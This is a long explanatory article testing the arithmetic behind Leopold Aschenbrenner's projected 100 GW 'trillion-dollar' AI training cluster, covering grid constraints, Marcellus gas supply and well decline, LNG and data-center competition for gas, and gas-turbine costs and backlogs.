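# Can the Trillion-Dollar AI Cluster Be Powered? The Power-Grid Objection to Aschenbrenner and the Natural-Gas Reply

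## What did Aschenbrenner project, and why do critics say it cannot be built in time?

Companies train the largest AI models in data centers, where thousands of chips work on one model for weeks or months and draw electricity day and night. Each generation of models has needed a bigger set of chips than the last. In a widely read forecast from June 2024, Aschenbrenner extended that growth to 2030 and projected a single cluster that would draw as much power as a hundred large nuclear reactors. Critics replied that nobody could build the power supply in time, whatever the merits of the AI. Aschenbrenner answered that the United States has enough natural gas to power it, if regulators and companies allow it.

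Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the forecast in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay series arguing that AI would rival human experts at most mental work by about 2027. He also runs a hedge fund called Situational Awareness. Its largest holding in early 2026 was the fuel-cell maker Bloom Energy, and it had earlier held large positions in the power producers Vistra and Constellation, according to *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies* (Goldman, 2026).

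So he has a financial interest in the subject. Bloom's fuel cells generate electricity at the customer's own site, which is most valuable when the grid cannot meet demand. His fund therefore stood to gain from both heavy AI demand for power and the shortage his critics describe. The fund lost about two-thirds of its value in July 2026, as Stanciuc (2026) recounts in *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value*, and sold its public stocks to the trading firm Citadel. By the end of September it again held options to buy Bloom shares, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*. His financial interest is a reason to check his arithmetic, which is easy because he shows his working.

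### The projection and its assumptions

*Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, is based on one trend. For almost a decade, the computing power used to train the largest models had grown by about half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year, which is a factor of about 3.2 each year and ten every two years. Aschenbrenner starts from the cluster that trained OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2022 and extends the trend. He counts chips in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100, the Nvidia chip that was then the industry's standard.

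| Year | Growth since 2022 | H100-equivalents | Cost | Power | His comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | (GPT-4) | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW | 10,000 homes |
| 2024 | ×10 | 100,000 | billions | 100 MW | 100,000 homes |
| 2026 | ×100 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 GW | the Hoover Dam, or a large reactor |
| 2028 | ×1,000 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 GW | a small or medium US state |
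| 2030 | ×10,000 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 GW | over 20% of US electricity production |

The last row is the "trillion-dollar cluster". The whole power column comes from one formula,

$$P(t) = 10\ \text{MW} \times 10^{\,0.5\,(t-2022)},$$

which for 2030 gives 10 MW × 10⁴, or 100 GW. Multiplying the chip column by 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent gives the same numbers.

The 100 GW figure depends on the assumption that each H100-equivalent draws one kilowatt. An H100 alone draws 700 watts, and the research firm SemiAnalysis put the figure at about 1,400 watts once cooling, networking and storage are included. Aschenbrenner rounds down to 1,000 to allow for some gains in efficiency, then holds the number fixed through 2030. A future chip that does the work of four H100s would thus draw 4 kilowatts. If chips became twice as efficient instead, the same trend in computing power would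 need only 50 GW. He expects that developers would then use the same power to do more computing. He may well be right, but the 100 GW figure is then partly a guess about how much computing developers will want. A builder who fell short of 100 GW could still hit the computing target with more efficient chips.

Aschenbrenner treats cost differently. Ten thousand GPT-4 clusters would cost $5 trillion at 2022 prices, so his $1 trillion figure requires computing to become about five times cheaper. He assumes that computing per dollar improves by roughly 35% a year, which compounds to a factor of six between 2024 and 2030. He calls all of these numbers back-of-the-envelope, and they are best read as accurate to within a factor of two or three.

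### How much electricity that is

A gigawatt (GW) measures the rate of producing or using electricity. Multiplying that rate by time gives the amount, which statisticians report in terawatt-hours (TWh), each equal to a thousand gigawatt-hours. A 100 GW cluster running for all 8,760 hours of a year would use 876 TWh, about 21% of the roughly 4,250 TWh that Aschenbrenner gives for annual US production. The whole country generates about 485 GW on average.

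A cluster is also hard to supply because it needs as much power at four in the morning as at noon, and grid operators have to match supply to demand from moment to moment. A solar farm with a nominal gigawatt of panels delivers perhaps a quarter of that averaged over a year, and needs batteries or a backup for the rest. Gas and nuclear plants can run more or less continuously.

The recent record of American power supply makes the size of the jump plain. By Aschenbrenner's account US generation had grown barely 5% in a decade, which is about 200 TWh. The 2030 cluster alone would need more than four times that amount, in six years. Utilities had just raised their own five-year growth forecast from 2.6% to 4.7%, or roughly another 200 TWh for every new use in the country put together. (He notes that the low growth hides some construction, since new wind and solar farms were replacing old coal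 plants. The gross additions were larger, perhaps one or two percent a year.)

All of this concerns one training cluster. Inference, or running finished models for users, needs additional chips and power, and several companies would be building at once. Aschenbrenner therefore makes a separate estimate for all AI computing worldwide and expresses its power use as a share of US electricity production to give a sense of scale. The middle column below applies the 4,250 TWh figure to his cluster table.

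| Year | Largest training cluster, as % of US electricity | All AI worldwide, as % of US electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.02% | 1–2% |
| 2026 | 0.2% | 5% |
| 2028 | 2% | 20% |
| 2030 | 21% | 100% |

Total AI power demand in 2030 would be about five times that of the largest cluster, though not all of it would fall on the American grid. The largest cluster's share would be much higher than in 2024, when it was one or two percent, because Aschenbrenner expects the field to consolidate into a few leading labs. This makes the 100 GW cluster a stronger claim than the projection that AI as a whole will need hundreds of gigawatts. Total demand could reach that level, spread over many sites and owners, without any single cluster reaching 100 GW.

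### The objection

Aschenbrenner agrees that power is scarce. He calls it "probably the single biggest constraint on the supply-side" and thinks it already limits 1 GW and 10 GW clusters, because the grid has little spare capacity and long-term contracts tie up most of the existing supply. He writes that chips might take a year to arrive, while power, land, permits and construction take much longer. He and his critics disagree about how quickly money and political will would overcome these obstacles.

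Critics focus on five things a cluster needs: generation, transmission and interconnection, permitting, chips, and financing. The cluster cannot be completed until the last of these is in place.

Generation is the most visible obstacle. In Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (2024), the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder pointed out that a typical power plant delivers about 1 GW, so the 2028 cluster would need ten new plants as well as the computers. Another physicist, Douglas Natelson, questioned the timeline in *Artificial intelligence, extrapolation, and physical constraints* (2024), a post on his blog Nanoscale Views. He wrote that siting and building a gigawatt-scale plant takes years by itself, and that nobody can simply declare that vastly more capacity will exist in three years. Natelson disclaims any expertise in AI, but his argument requires little of it. The argument does depend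 on the type of plant. Aschenbrenner himself observes that a reactor takes about a decade, but his reply relies on gas plants, which he thinks take about two years.

The electricity then has to reach the chips. Transmission lines carry it over long distances at high voltage, and interconnection is the process of studying, approving and building the link between the grid and a new plant or a large new customer. Meta was trying to buy power in April 2024, two months before the essay appeared, when its head, Mark Zuckerberg, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in *Mark Zuckerberg* that companies would run into energy constraints before they ran out of reasons to spend. New lines cross private and public land, and he said a massive facility would take many years of lead time. He said Meta would probably build bigger clusters if it could get the energy.

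Patel asked whether the problem was ultimately money, and what would happen if someone had $1 trillion to spend. "I think it's time," Zuckerberg answered. He said that data centers commonly drew 50 to 100 MW, that a big one drew perhaps 150, and that nobody had yet built one of a gigawatt. These figures are close to the 2024 row of Aschenbrenner's table, so the two men agreed about the starting point. Zuckerberg also expected gigawatt sites to come eventually, but not within a year. His remarks are evidence for a delay of unknown length, but not for a limit on how large data centers can get.

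Permitting affects both of those parts, since plants and lines need approval from several levels of government. Zuckerberg described energy as far more heavily regulated than software. Aschenbrenner also blames utility regulation, environmental review under the National Environmental Policy Act and the rules of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate transmission, for stretching projects of a few years to a decade. But he calls these barriers "entirely self-made" and thinks a frightened enough government would change them, whereas critics treat the permitting system as a fact that any forecast has to include.

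Natelson's example for chips is TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes most of the world's advanced processors. TSMC was about as motivated as a company can be to open its new Arizona factories, yet the first had already taken three years and the second had slipped to about 2028. Aschenbrenner himself doubted American chip factories and preferred to see them in Japan and South Korea, so the example weakens his plan less than it seems to. It still shows that a motivated, well-funded company can run years late. Aschenbrenner estimates that the trillion-dollar cluster would take roughly a full year of TSMC's most advanced production, but he considers chips a smaller constraint than power. Zuckerberg also thought the chip shortage was easing.

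Early critics challenged the financing least. Aschenbrenner projects that worldwide AI investment will reach $8 trillion a year by 2030. He equates $1 trillion a year with about 3% of US GDP, so $8 trillion would be close to a quarter of US GDP. Investors would provide that much only if revenue kept rising steeply, and Zuckerberg acknowledged that at some point the spending would stop being worth it.

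Hossenfelder's broader complaint is that a country cannot multiply its output of one advanced product without also multiplying the output of every component, and that each step requires approved plans and people to do the work. She thought it out of touch to expect a 100 GW cluster and a robot workforce within six years. She cites CERN, the European physics laboratory, which spent years and $20 million just on a plan for its next collider. That comparison is weak, because a publicly funded laboratory with many member governments has none of the commercial urgency of a technology company. Her point about components is better, but she gives no lead times for any of them, so it remains a general reason for doubt.

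Patel raised the objection with Aschenbrenner on the day the essay came out, in the episode *Leopold Aschenbrenner*. He recalled Zuckerberg asking whether anyone was going to build another Three Gorges Dam. (The Chinese dam has a capacity of 22.5 GW, far more than a gigawatt site needs, but the 2030 cluster would need more than four such dams.) Patel asked who could build 10 GW, and whether anyone would really feed 100 GW into one physical data center. Aschenbrenner replied that "10 GW is happening" and cited a press report that Microsoft and OpenAI were planning a $100 billion cluster. When Patel asked whether that meant 1 GW or 10, Aschenbrenner did not know. The report was weak support for his claim, because he put the cost of a 10 GW cluster at a couple of hundred billion dollars, which would make a $100 billion cluster about half that size, and because a reported plan is a long way from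 a connected power supply.

Aschenbrenner says in a footnote that a key uncertainty is whether a training run must happen at one physical site. He writes that finding the power would be a lot easier if developers could spread the run over a hundred locations. Each site would then need 1 GW, which a grid can absorb far more readily than 100 GW, but the total generation, chips and money required would stay the same.

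### What the objection would prove

Aschenbrenner's best-known prediction, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive around 2027, could be correct even if the critics are right that no 100 GW cluster will exist in 2030. By AGI he means roughly a system that can do the job of any remote worker. In the essay he thinks it "pretty likely" that a cluster of about $100 billion or less will be enough for AGI, and in the interview with Patel his best guess is a cluster in the 10 GW range. At his own prices the two figures differ by only about a factor of two, and each is at least ten times smaller than the trillion-dollar cluster in power or in cost. He reserves the trillion-dollar cluster for training and running superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, or for AGI if it turns out harder than he expects.

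An objection that held at 10 GW would damage Aschenbrenner's forecast much more, but it would still only delay it, because he also expects better algorithms to add another half an order of magnitude a year. If clusters stayed at 1 GW, his figure for 2026, algorithms alone would take until 2030 to supply the hundredfold gain he expected from algorithms and bigger clusters together by 2028. This estimate is probably too generous to him, since researchers need chips to find better algorithms. He has conceded something close to this. In a November 2026 letter to his investors, reported by 晓静 (2026) in *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信*, he wrote that AI researchers may produce fifty times as much code while the number of experiments only about doubles, because computing power is scarce.

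In the same letter, Aschenbrenner forecasts "full-on superintelligence" in 2028, according to *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026). That is two years before the 100 GW cluster was due, and the forecast is based mainly on AI speeding up AI research. His timeline therefore now depends even less on the last row of the table than it did in 2024.

Hossenfelder's position shows that the two questions are separate, since she agrees that AI will soon outsmart people but rejects the 100 GW cluster. She also rejects the explosive growth that Aschenbrenner expects afterwards. That growth does depend on computing at a large scale, because he imagines the equivalent of 100 million automated researchers working on tens of millions of chips, and a shortage of power would limit how many of them could run.

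The power supply could also determine where the clusters run. Aschenbrenner told Patel that China had added as much generating capacity in a decade as the entire American grid, and that some companies were already looking to the Middle East for sites. If enough power could not be built in time in the United States but could be elsewhere, companies would build the clusters abroad. That is the outcome he most wants to prevent, and it is why he is prepared to set climate commitments aside and burn gas.

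## Is there enough natural gas for a 100 GW cluster?

Aschenbrenner's case for gas starts with the Marcellus and Utica shales, two layers of gas-bearing rock around Pennsylvania that were producing about 36 billion cubic feet a day (Bcf/d) in 2024. In Situational Awareness, he calculates that this gas could continuously generate just under 150 GW with ordinary generators, or 250 GW with combined-cycle plants, which also use the turbine's waste heat. He thanks the energy writer Austin Vernon for help with these estimates.

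The region's gas already has buyers, so Aschenbrenner proposes drilling for more. He estimates that 1,200 new wells would supply the 100 GW cluster. A rig can drill about three wells a month, so 40 rigs, the number then working in the Marcellus, would need about ten months. The Marcellus had about 80 rigs as recently as 2019, so he infers that adding 40 would not be a strain. He told Patel that the cluster could go in West Texas or southwest Pennsylvania, next to the gas, and called the 10 GW version "super easy" and the 100 GW version "pretty doable".

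Aschenbrenner insists on American sites for security reasons. "Would you do the Manhattan Project in the UAE?" he asked Patel, referring to companies seeking money and electricity in the Gulf monarchies. A host government with physical access to a cluster could more easily copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, and perhaps pass them to China. It could also seize the chips. If the Gulf states seized a quarter of the world's AI computing, everyone else would have only three times as much, which he considers too small a lead when superintelligence is at stake. Even an unspoken threat to steal the weights or seize the chips would give those governments influence over the technology. Some people answer that the Gulf states would otherwise take their money to China. He would offer them AI products and older models instead of clusters.

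This argument rules out building in the Gulf but still allows sites outside Pennsylvania, since Aschenbrenner accepts allied democracies, and Canada and Australia are both large gas producers. His worry also depends on the clusters being as powerful as he expects. If they are, their location matters a great deal, and so does whether American gas would be enough.

### How much gas the cluster would burn

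A 100 GW cluster running around the clock uses

$$100\ \text{GW} \times 24\ \text{h} = 2.4\ \text{billion kWh per day}.$$

Aschenbrenner's two ratios give the gas needed to generate 100 GW. If 36 Bcf/d supports 250 GW in combined-cycle plants, 100 GW needs 36 × 100/250, or 14.4 Bcf/d. With simpler generators, it needs 36 × 100/150, or 24 Bcf/d. Both ratios are realistic. A cubic foot of gas holds about 0.30 kWh of heat, so they correspond to plants that turn about 55% and 33% of the heat into electricity. In a footnote, he uses a figure in between, 0.13 kWh of electricity per cubic foot, which gives 18.5 Bcf/d.

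Aschenbrenner assumes that a new well produces about 0.01 Bcf/d. At that rate, the cluster would need 1,440 wells with combined-cycle plants. With simpler generators, which are less efficient but quicker to install, it would need 2,400, twice his estimate of 1,200. His estimate works only for combined-cycle plants, and only if each well produces 0.012 Bcf/d, which rounds to 0.01.

The 10 GW cluster would be much easier to fuel. It would burn 1.4 to 2.4 Bcf/d, roughly 1% to 2% of current US output, so Aschenbrenner's "few percent" is, if anything, too high.

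### Replacing the wells as they decline

Aschenbrenner makes a larger mistake in estimating how many new wells it would take to replace the gas the cluster burns. He writes in a footnote that each well produces about 20 Bcf over its lifetime, so two new wells a month, which is less than one rig's work, would replace the depleted reserves. But two wells add only 40 Bcf, and the cluster would burn about 440 Bcf a month with combined-cycle plants or 730 Bcf with simpler generators. Replacing that would take 22 to 36 wells a month, or 7 to 12 rigs. Two wells a month would be roughly enough for a 10 GW cluster, so he may have dropped a factor of ten.

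The work is also heaviest at the start, because of the way shale wells decline. Shale is so dense that gas barely moves through it. Drillers run the well sideways through the rock and pump in water and sand to crack it open. Gas beside the cracks rushes out in the first months. The rest has to seep through solid rock, so output falls steeply at first and then slowly for decades. A simple approximation is

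$$q(t) = \frac{q_0}{1 + Dt},$$

where *q*₀ is the starting output, *t* is the well's age in years and *D* sets the speed of the decline.

With *D* = 0.5, a well that starts at 0.01 Bcf/d loses a third of its output in the first year and produces almost exactly 20 Bcf in thirty years. That is the decline his own two figures imply. It is gentle for shale, where wells commonly lose more than half their output in the first year. With *D* = 1.5 the well loses 60%. (Good Marcellus wells often start above 0.01 Bcf/d and then fall fast, so the truth for them probably lies somewhere between the two cases.)

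While the rigs are still working towards 14.4 Bcf/d, the earliest wells are already fading. If rigs drill *r* wells a year, total output after *T* years is (*r q*₀/*D*) ln(1 + *DT*). Forty rigs drill 1,440 wells a year, which gives these times:

| | Combined-cycle plants | Simpler generators |
|---|---|---|
| Gas for 100 GW | 14.4 Bcf/d | 24 Bcf/d |
| Wells needed if none declined | 1,440 | 2,400 |
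| Time for 40 rigs, no decline | 12 months | 20 months |
| Time if wells lose a third in year one | 16 months | 31 months |
| Time if wells lose 60% in year one | 28 months | 7.5 years |
| Long-run replacement, at 20 Bcf per well | 22 wells a month | 36 wells a month |

In the two combined-cycle cases with decline, the wells would lose a further 4 to 6 Bcf/d in the year after the field reached its target, so 11 to 17 rigs would have to keep drilling to keep output steady. Aschenbrenner's "less than a year" is therefore too short even on his own figures for the wells. About two years of heavy drilling would still fit easily before 2030 if the gas went to efficient plants and drilling started early enough.

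### What American producers have managed

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal agency for energy statistics, published these figures in its *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) in November. Dry gas is natural gas with the heavier liquids removed, and LNG is natural gas chilled into a liquid for export by ship.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
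| US dry gas production, Bcf/d | 103.1 | 107.6 | 113.0 | 117.6 |
| US consumption, Bcf/d | 90.3 | 91.9 | 92.4 | 94.4 |
| LNG exports, Bcf/d | 11.9 | 15.1 | 17.6 | 19.0 |
| Price, dollars per million Btu | 2.19 | 3.53 | 3.37 | 2.88 |

The trillion-dollar cluster would use about 13% of this year's natural gas production if combined-cycle plants powered it, or 21% if simpler generators did. Production should grow by 14.5 Bcf/d between 2024 and 2027, almost exactly what the cluster would need with combined-cycle plants. American drillers can therefore add that much gas in three years, and are doing so at moderate prices.

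US gas production is growing more slowly than Aschenbrenner suggested, though. He writes that it more than doubled in a decade, and told Patel it had "almost doubled". Shale gas did grow that fast, but total production rose by less than half in the decade to 2024, from roughly 70 Bcf/d. He imagined one more doubling over seven years, which requires growth of about 10% a year, while EIA's figures for 2024 to 2027 work out at 4.5%. A single cluster would not require production to double, but powering all the AI he projects worldwide for 2030 might, since generating that much electricity from American gas would take about 70 Bcf/d even in the most efficient plants.

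A shortage of rigs looks like a minor problem. The number of rigs drilling for gas in the lower 48 states fell by 36% between 2019 and 2025 while output rose, according to the consulting firm BCG (2025), because each rig now brings in more gas. By EIA's count, Appalachia, which contains the Marcellus and Utica, also had 824 wells in April 2024 that companies had drilled but not yet opened for production. At 0.01 Bcf/d each, those could supply more than half of the cluster's gas in the efficient case. Only some of them are spare, since companies always have wells waiting for a crew to open them.

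The next wells may not be as productive as the last. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie thinks producers have already developed much of the best rock in the Marcellus and the other big fields, and that productivity gains are slowing, according to World Oil's *Wood Mackenzie* (2026). EIA also warned that its measure of new output per rig becomes unstable when the number of rigs changes quickly. Doubling the rig count in a few months would be such a change, so his figures of three wells per rig and 0.01 Bcf/d per well might not hold.

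### Pipelines and the choice of site

Aschenbrenner bases his calculation on Appalachian gas, but production there has hardly grown since he made it. EIA attributes the slow growth to a shortage of pipelines to carry gas out of the region, which produced 36.6 Bcf/d in 2025, or 31% of the US total. In February 2026, EIA expected Appalachian output to rise by only 0.3 Bcf/d in 2026 and 0.5 Bcf/d in 2027, even with the new Mountain Valley Pipeline in service.

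The region's output has grown much faster before. It rose from 7.8 Bcf/d in 2012 to 23.8 Bcf/d in 2017, according to the EIA, an average gain of 3.2 Bcf/d a year. At that pace, adding 14.4 Bcf/d would take four and a half years. If that growth had started when the essay came out, the region could have supplied the gas by the end of 2028. If it started now, the gas would arrive in the middle of 2031, and the 24 Bcf/d for simpler generators would arrive around the middle of 2034. Output might grow faster than it did from 2012 to 2017, when drillers were also waiting for pipelines, if a buyer paid for the wells in advance.

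The pipeline shortage is partly an argument for Aschenbrenner's plan. RBN Energy's *Don't Stop Believin'* says that local demand, pipeline capacity and price limit Appalachia's gas output. A cluster in southwest Pennsylvania would add local demand, and it would send data out over fiber-optic cable rather than gas through pipelines. RBN Energy's *Drill Down Report Marcellus/Utica Gas Production and Pipeline Egress* (2025) judges that the region could produce considerably more gas if it had the customers and the pipelines.

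A cluster built next to a gas field would still need pipelines. A 100 GW site would need 14.4 Bcf/d from wells scattered over several counties or states. The Mountain Valley Pipeline carries about 2 Bcf/d, so the site would need the equivalent of seven such pipelines, or twelve if it used simpler generators. A 1 GW site needs only 0.14 Bcf/d, so splitting the training run among many sites would make the fuel much easier to deliver.

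West Texas has a different problem, which is that its gas supply depends on oil production. The Permian Basin was producing about 25 Bcf/d of gas in spring 2024, according to the EIA, but most of it is a byproduct of drilling for oil. That has made the gas extremely cheap, and at times the pipelines out of the area have been so full that producers paid customers to take it. A data center could use that surplus, but even a large new gas customer has little influence over how much oil is pumped. Wood Mackenzie says in World Oil's report that gas from oil wells supplied about half of the growth in US gas supply over the past decade and will supply less than a fifth over the next.

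### Exports, other data centers and price

Exporters want the same new gas. EIA expects US production to grow by 14.5 Bcf/d between 2024 and 2027, with LNG exports accounting for 7.1 Bcf/d of that growth. Staines (2025) reports in *Data centers to lift US gas demand but LNG looms larger* that analysts at an industry forum in late 2025 expected data centers to affect the gas market much less than LNG. The research firm East Daley Analytics expects exports to take about 35 Bcf/d by 2035, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *35 Bcf/d of LNG Demand by 2035* (2026).

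Foreign buyers can also pay more than the American price. In October 2026 gas cost about $28.50 per million Btu in both Europe and East Asia, up from about $11 in February. EIA expects the American price to average $3.37 for the year. The US–Iran conflict began at the end of February, and strikes on tankers have kept exports through the Strait of Hormuz well below their earlier level. (The conflict also gives Aschenbrenner a new reason since 2024 to oppose Gulf sites.) American gas stays cheap because the export terminals can liquefy only a limited amount, so each new terminal lets overseas buyers compete for more of it.

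Other data centers would compete for the gas too. Tom's Hardware's *US AI data centers projected to become the fifth-largest natural gas consumer* reports a September 2026 projection that US data centers will add 15 Bcf/d of gas use by 2035, more than double an earlier forecast of 6.9. Oil & Gas Watch's *U.S. data centers could use more gas than Germany and Japan combined* (2026) attributes the projection, which news sites credited to Bloomberg, to the company's energy-research arm, BloombergNEF. The 15 Bcf/d covers only data centers that get their power from the grid. Gas plants built directly for data centers would burn another 2.9 to 3.4 Bcf/d, for a total of about 18. BloombergNEF reached its 15 Bcf/d even though many planned projects may never be finished, according to ServerNews' *Дата-центры США будут потреблять больше газа, чем большинство стран* (2026).

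In combined-cycle plants, 15 Bcf/d would generate about 104 GW around the clock. BloombergNEF thus expects growth in grid-connected data centers nationwide to require about as much gas by 2035 as Aschenbrenner's single cluster would in 2030. Other forecasts are lower. PwC's *Adapting natural gas infrastructure to meet AI’s energy demand* gives a range of 7.6 to 11.5 Bcf/d for 2035. For 2030, Argus Media's *US gas demand may grow 25 Bcf/d by 2030* (2025) cites forecasts of about 5 Bcf/d from East Daley and 4 to 8 from an analyst at the oil company ConocoPhillips. JPT's *How AI’s Power Appetite Is Opening a New Market for Natural Gas* gives a maximum of 6 for the same year. All of these 2030 figures are too low to include a 100 GW cluster running on gas. But they are forecasts of demand, and are little guide to how much drillers could supply. BloombergNEF more than doubled its forecast for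 grid-connected sites within nine months.

All this demand should eventually raise the price. BloombergNEF's *Global Gas and LNG Outlook* (2026) projects that exports and data centers together could turn the American gas surplus into a deficit as early as 2028. East Daley expects a price of $5 per million Btu by 2031, and Wood Mackenzie expects nearly that much by 2035, after adjusting for inflation. Such forecasts deserve some caution. In February 2026, EIA was predicting a rise to $4.31, as Oil & Gas Journal's *EIA* reported, but by November it expected the price to fall below $3 in 2027.

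Even at $5, the cluster's owner could afford the gas. Fuel for 100 GW of combined-cycle plants would cost about $18 billion a year at the 2026 price and $27 billion at $5, which is less than 3% of the cost of building the cluster. Households, factories and ordinary power plants would also pay the higher price, and many of them would find it harder to justify. American homes and businesses use about 36 Bcf/d in winter, mostly for heating, and the cluster's plants would still burn 14.4 Bcf/d during cold snaps.

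## Can gas power be built fast enough, and is regulation what delays it?

Aschenbrenner concedes in Situational Awareness that turbines and generators would be harder to get than the gas to run them, but he thinks the job is manageable. He estimates that 100 GW of gas plants would require about $100 billion in capital expenditure. He expects combined-cycle plants to take about two years to build, and simpler generators to take less. He attributes the rest of the delay to barriers he calls "entirely self-made".

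He sees two ways past those barriers. The government and the technology companies could set their climate commitments aside and burn gas, which he considers the fast and obvious solution. If they refuse, he wants deregulation broad enough to allow huge projects in solar with batteries, small nuclear reactors and geothermal power.

### What the plants would cost

A budget of $100 billion for 100 GW is $1,000 per kilowatt, well below current prices. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, compared the equipment that data centers were buying. The table uses its figures, and the last column shows what 100 GW would cost at each price.

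| Equipment | Installed cost per kW | Wait after ordering | Cost of 100 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbines adapted from jet engines | $1,700–2,000 | 18–36 months | $170–200 billion |
| Small industrial turbines | $1,500–1,800 | 12–36 months | $150–180 billion |
| Piston engines | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months | $170–200 billion |
| Fuel cells | $3,000–4,000 | weeks to install | $300–400 billion |

Large combined-cycle plants have also become expensive. John Ketchum, who runs the power company NextEra, said in March 2025 that a plant it had built for $785 per kilowatt in 2022 would now cost $2,400. Aschenbrenner's figure was reasonable for 2022 but is now about half the actual cost. It would barely cover the turbines. Patel and Dean (2025) write in *Thoughts on the AI buildout* that the three largest turbine makers expected to earn about $100 billion from roughly 100 GW of turbines over five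 years, or about $1,000 per kilowatt.

Gas turbine prices have since risen again. GE Vernova, which dominates the market with Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi, expects its 2026 orders to cost about 50% more per kilowatt than its 2025 orders (Ehsan 2026, *AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%*).

### The wait for turbines

Aschenbrenner's two-year estimate is about right for construction. Pandey and colleagues also give about two years for a large combined-cycle plant, but they start counting when the turbine arrives, which in 2026 could be long after it was ordered.

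Ehsan reports that GE Vernova shipped 5 GW of gas turbines in the third quarter of 2026 and signed contracts for another 11 GW. Its orders and reservations totaled 122 GW, about six years of shipments at that rate. In July it was taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*), and by October it had sold several delivery slots for 2032. Siemens had a backlog of nearly 70 GW and waits of three years or more (Penrod 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). A developer who ordered from Siemens today would get turbines in late 2029 at the earliest and might have a finished plant in 2031.

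*US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, 2026) estimates that waits for turbines have grown from about 18 months to three or four years. That stretches the total development time for a gas plant from about two years to at least four, and up to six for combined-cycle plants. Aschenbrenner's estimate reflects market conditions before the boom he predicted.

A combined-cycle plant needs fewer gas turbines than its total output suggests, because a steam turbine supplies part of the power. Pandey and colleagues estimate that the steam turbine adds 50–80% to the gas turbines' output, so the 100 GW trillion-dollar cluster would need 56 to 67 GW of gas turbines. GE Vernova plans to raise its production to 24 GW a year. The cluster would take all of that for two to three years, leaving none for about 100 other gas customers in 25 countries, only a fifth of whom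 are buying for data centers. A 10 GW cluster would take about a quarter of one year's production, which a rich buyer could plausibly secure by ordering early or buying someone else's place in the queue.

### Would paying more produce more turbines?

Dwarkesh Patel, who had pressed Aschenbrenner on power in 2024, later became more optimistic. He and Romeo Dean, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, point out that power generation is only about 7% of a data center's cost, while chips are 60–70%. Paying twice as much for generation would therefore raise the total cost by only about 7%, which would easily be worth it if it got the chips running sooner.

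Pandey and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimate that a gigawatt of AI computing earns $10–12 billion in revenue a year. If a gas plant costs $2 billion per gigawatt, paying double would add $2 billion, which the data center would take in within two and a half months. Power companies and factories have no comparable reason to pay so much, so AI companies should be able to outbid them for scarce turbines.

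Outbidding another customer for a turbine changes where it goes but doesn't increase the total supply. Patel and Dean think the extra money would also expand production. The three big makers invest about $5 billion a year across all their divisions, so an extra $100 billion would equal twenty years of investment. The makers hesitate to expand because a new factory takes decades to pay for itself, but with enough money up front, they could build without worrying about demand in 2040.

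Pandey and colleagues report that Siemens plans to increase its turbine output from about 20 GW a year to more than 30 GW by 2028–2030, and that Mitsubishi plans a 30% increase. But GE Vernova's 24 GW would only restore its output of 2007–2016, and neither GE Vernova nor Siemens planned to enlarge its factories. GE shipped more than 60 GW in 2001, before orders collapsed along with the dot-com bubble. The industry can build far more than it does now, but that collapse has made it reluctant to.

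So far, higher prices have raised profits faster than output. The profit margin of GE Vernova's power division rose by eight percentage points to 21.4%, and the company agreed to buy Trench Group, a maker of high-voltage equipment, for $9 billion. Orders may also have peaked. GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, told investors in October that turbine orders and reservations had slowed (Martucci 2026, *GE Vernova in $9B deal to buy high-voltage manufacturer*). Orders and reservations were still running at twice the rate of shipments.

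Even a manufacturer that wanted to expand would need more turbine blades, which have to survive extreme heat and are mostly made from single-crystal nickel alloys. Only four Western companies make them, and they also supply jet engine makers. The alloys use yttrium, which China places under export control. Paying GE Vernova double does little to increase production unless it also pays the blade makers to expand, and they are smaller companies that a bust would hurt more.

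Money has done more to increase the supply of other kinds of generator. By the end of 2025, twelve suppliers had each won more than 400 MW of American data center orders. Some came from other industries, including Wärtsilä, which makes ship engines, and Boom Supersonic, which is developing a passenger jet. Doosan, a Korean manufacturer, sold 1.9 GW of large turbines to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the Italian maker Ansaldo has returned to the American market, according to *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (Sonal Patel, 2026). Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues conclude that getting around the big makers' limits proved far easier than many had feared. That is true for sites of about a gigawatt, but newcomers like these would need decades to equip the trillion-dollar cluster, since Bloom Energy was aiming for 2 GW a year by the end of 2026 and Boom for 2 GW a year by 2029.

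### Generating power on site

Most of this smaller equipment goes into behind-the-meter power, which a data center generates and uses on its own site. A site that takes nothing from the public grid can skip interconnection, which now takes about five years in many places. In Texas, developers requested tens of gigawatts a month in 2025, while approvals over a whole year totaled little more than 1 GW. Many requests are speculative, because developers apply to several utilities at once. Of the 35 GW requested from the utility AEP Ohio by mid-2024, 68% came from developers who did not control any land.

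A data center without a grid connection needs spare generators to cover breakdowns and maintenance. In two worked examples from Pandey and colleagues, a 200 MW data center needs 270 MW of turbines or 286 MW of engines. At those ratios, a 100 GW cluster would need about 135 GW of turbines or 143 GW of engines.

AI companies have reduced this burden by accepting more power outages. The American grid delivers power 99.93% of the time, so it is out for about six hours a year. Meta aims for only 99% at many of its AI data centers, which allows up to 88 hours a year without power, and these centers have no backup generators. A training run can restart from a saved copy, so an outage mainly delays it.

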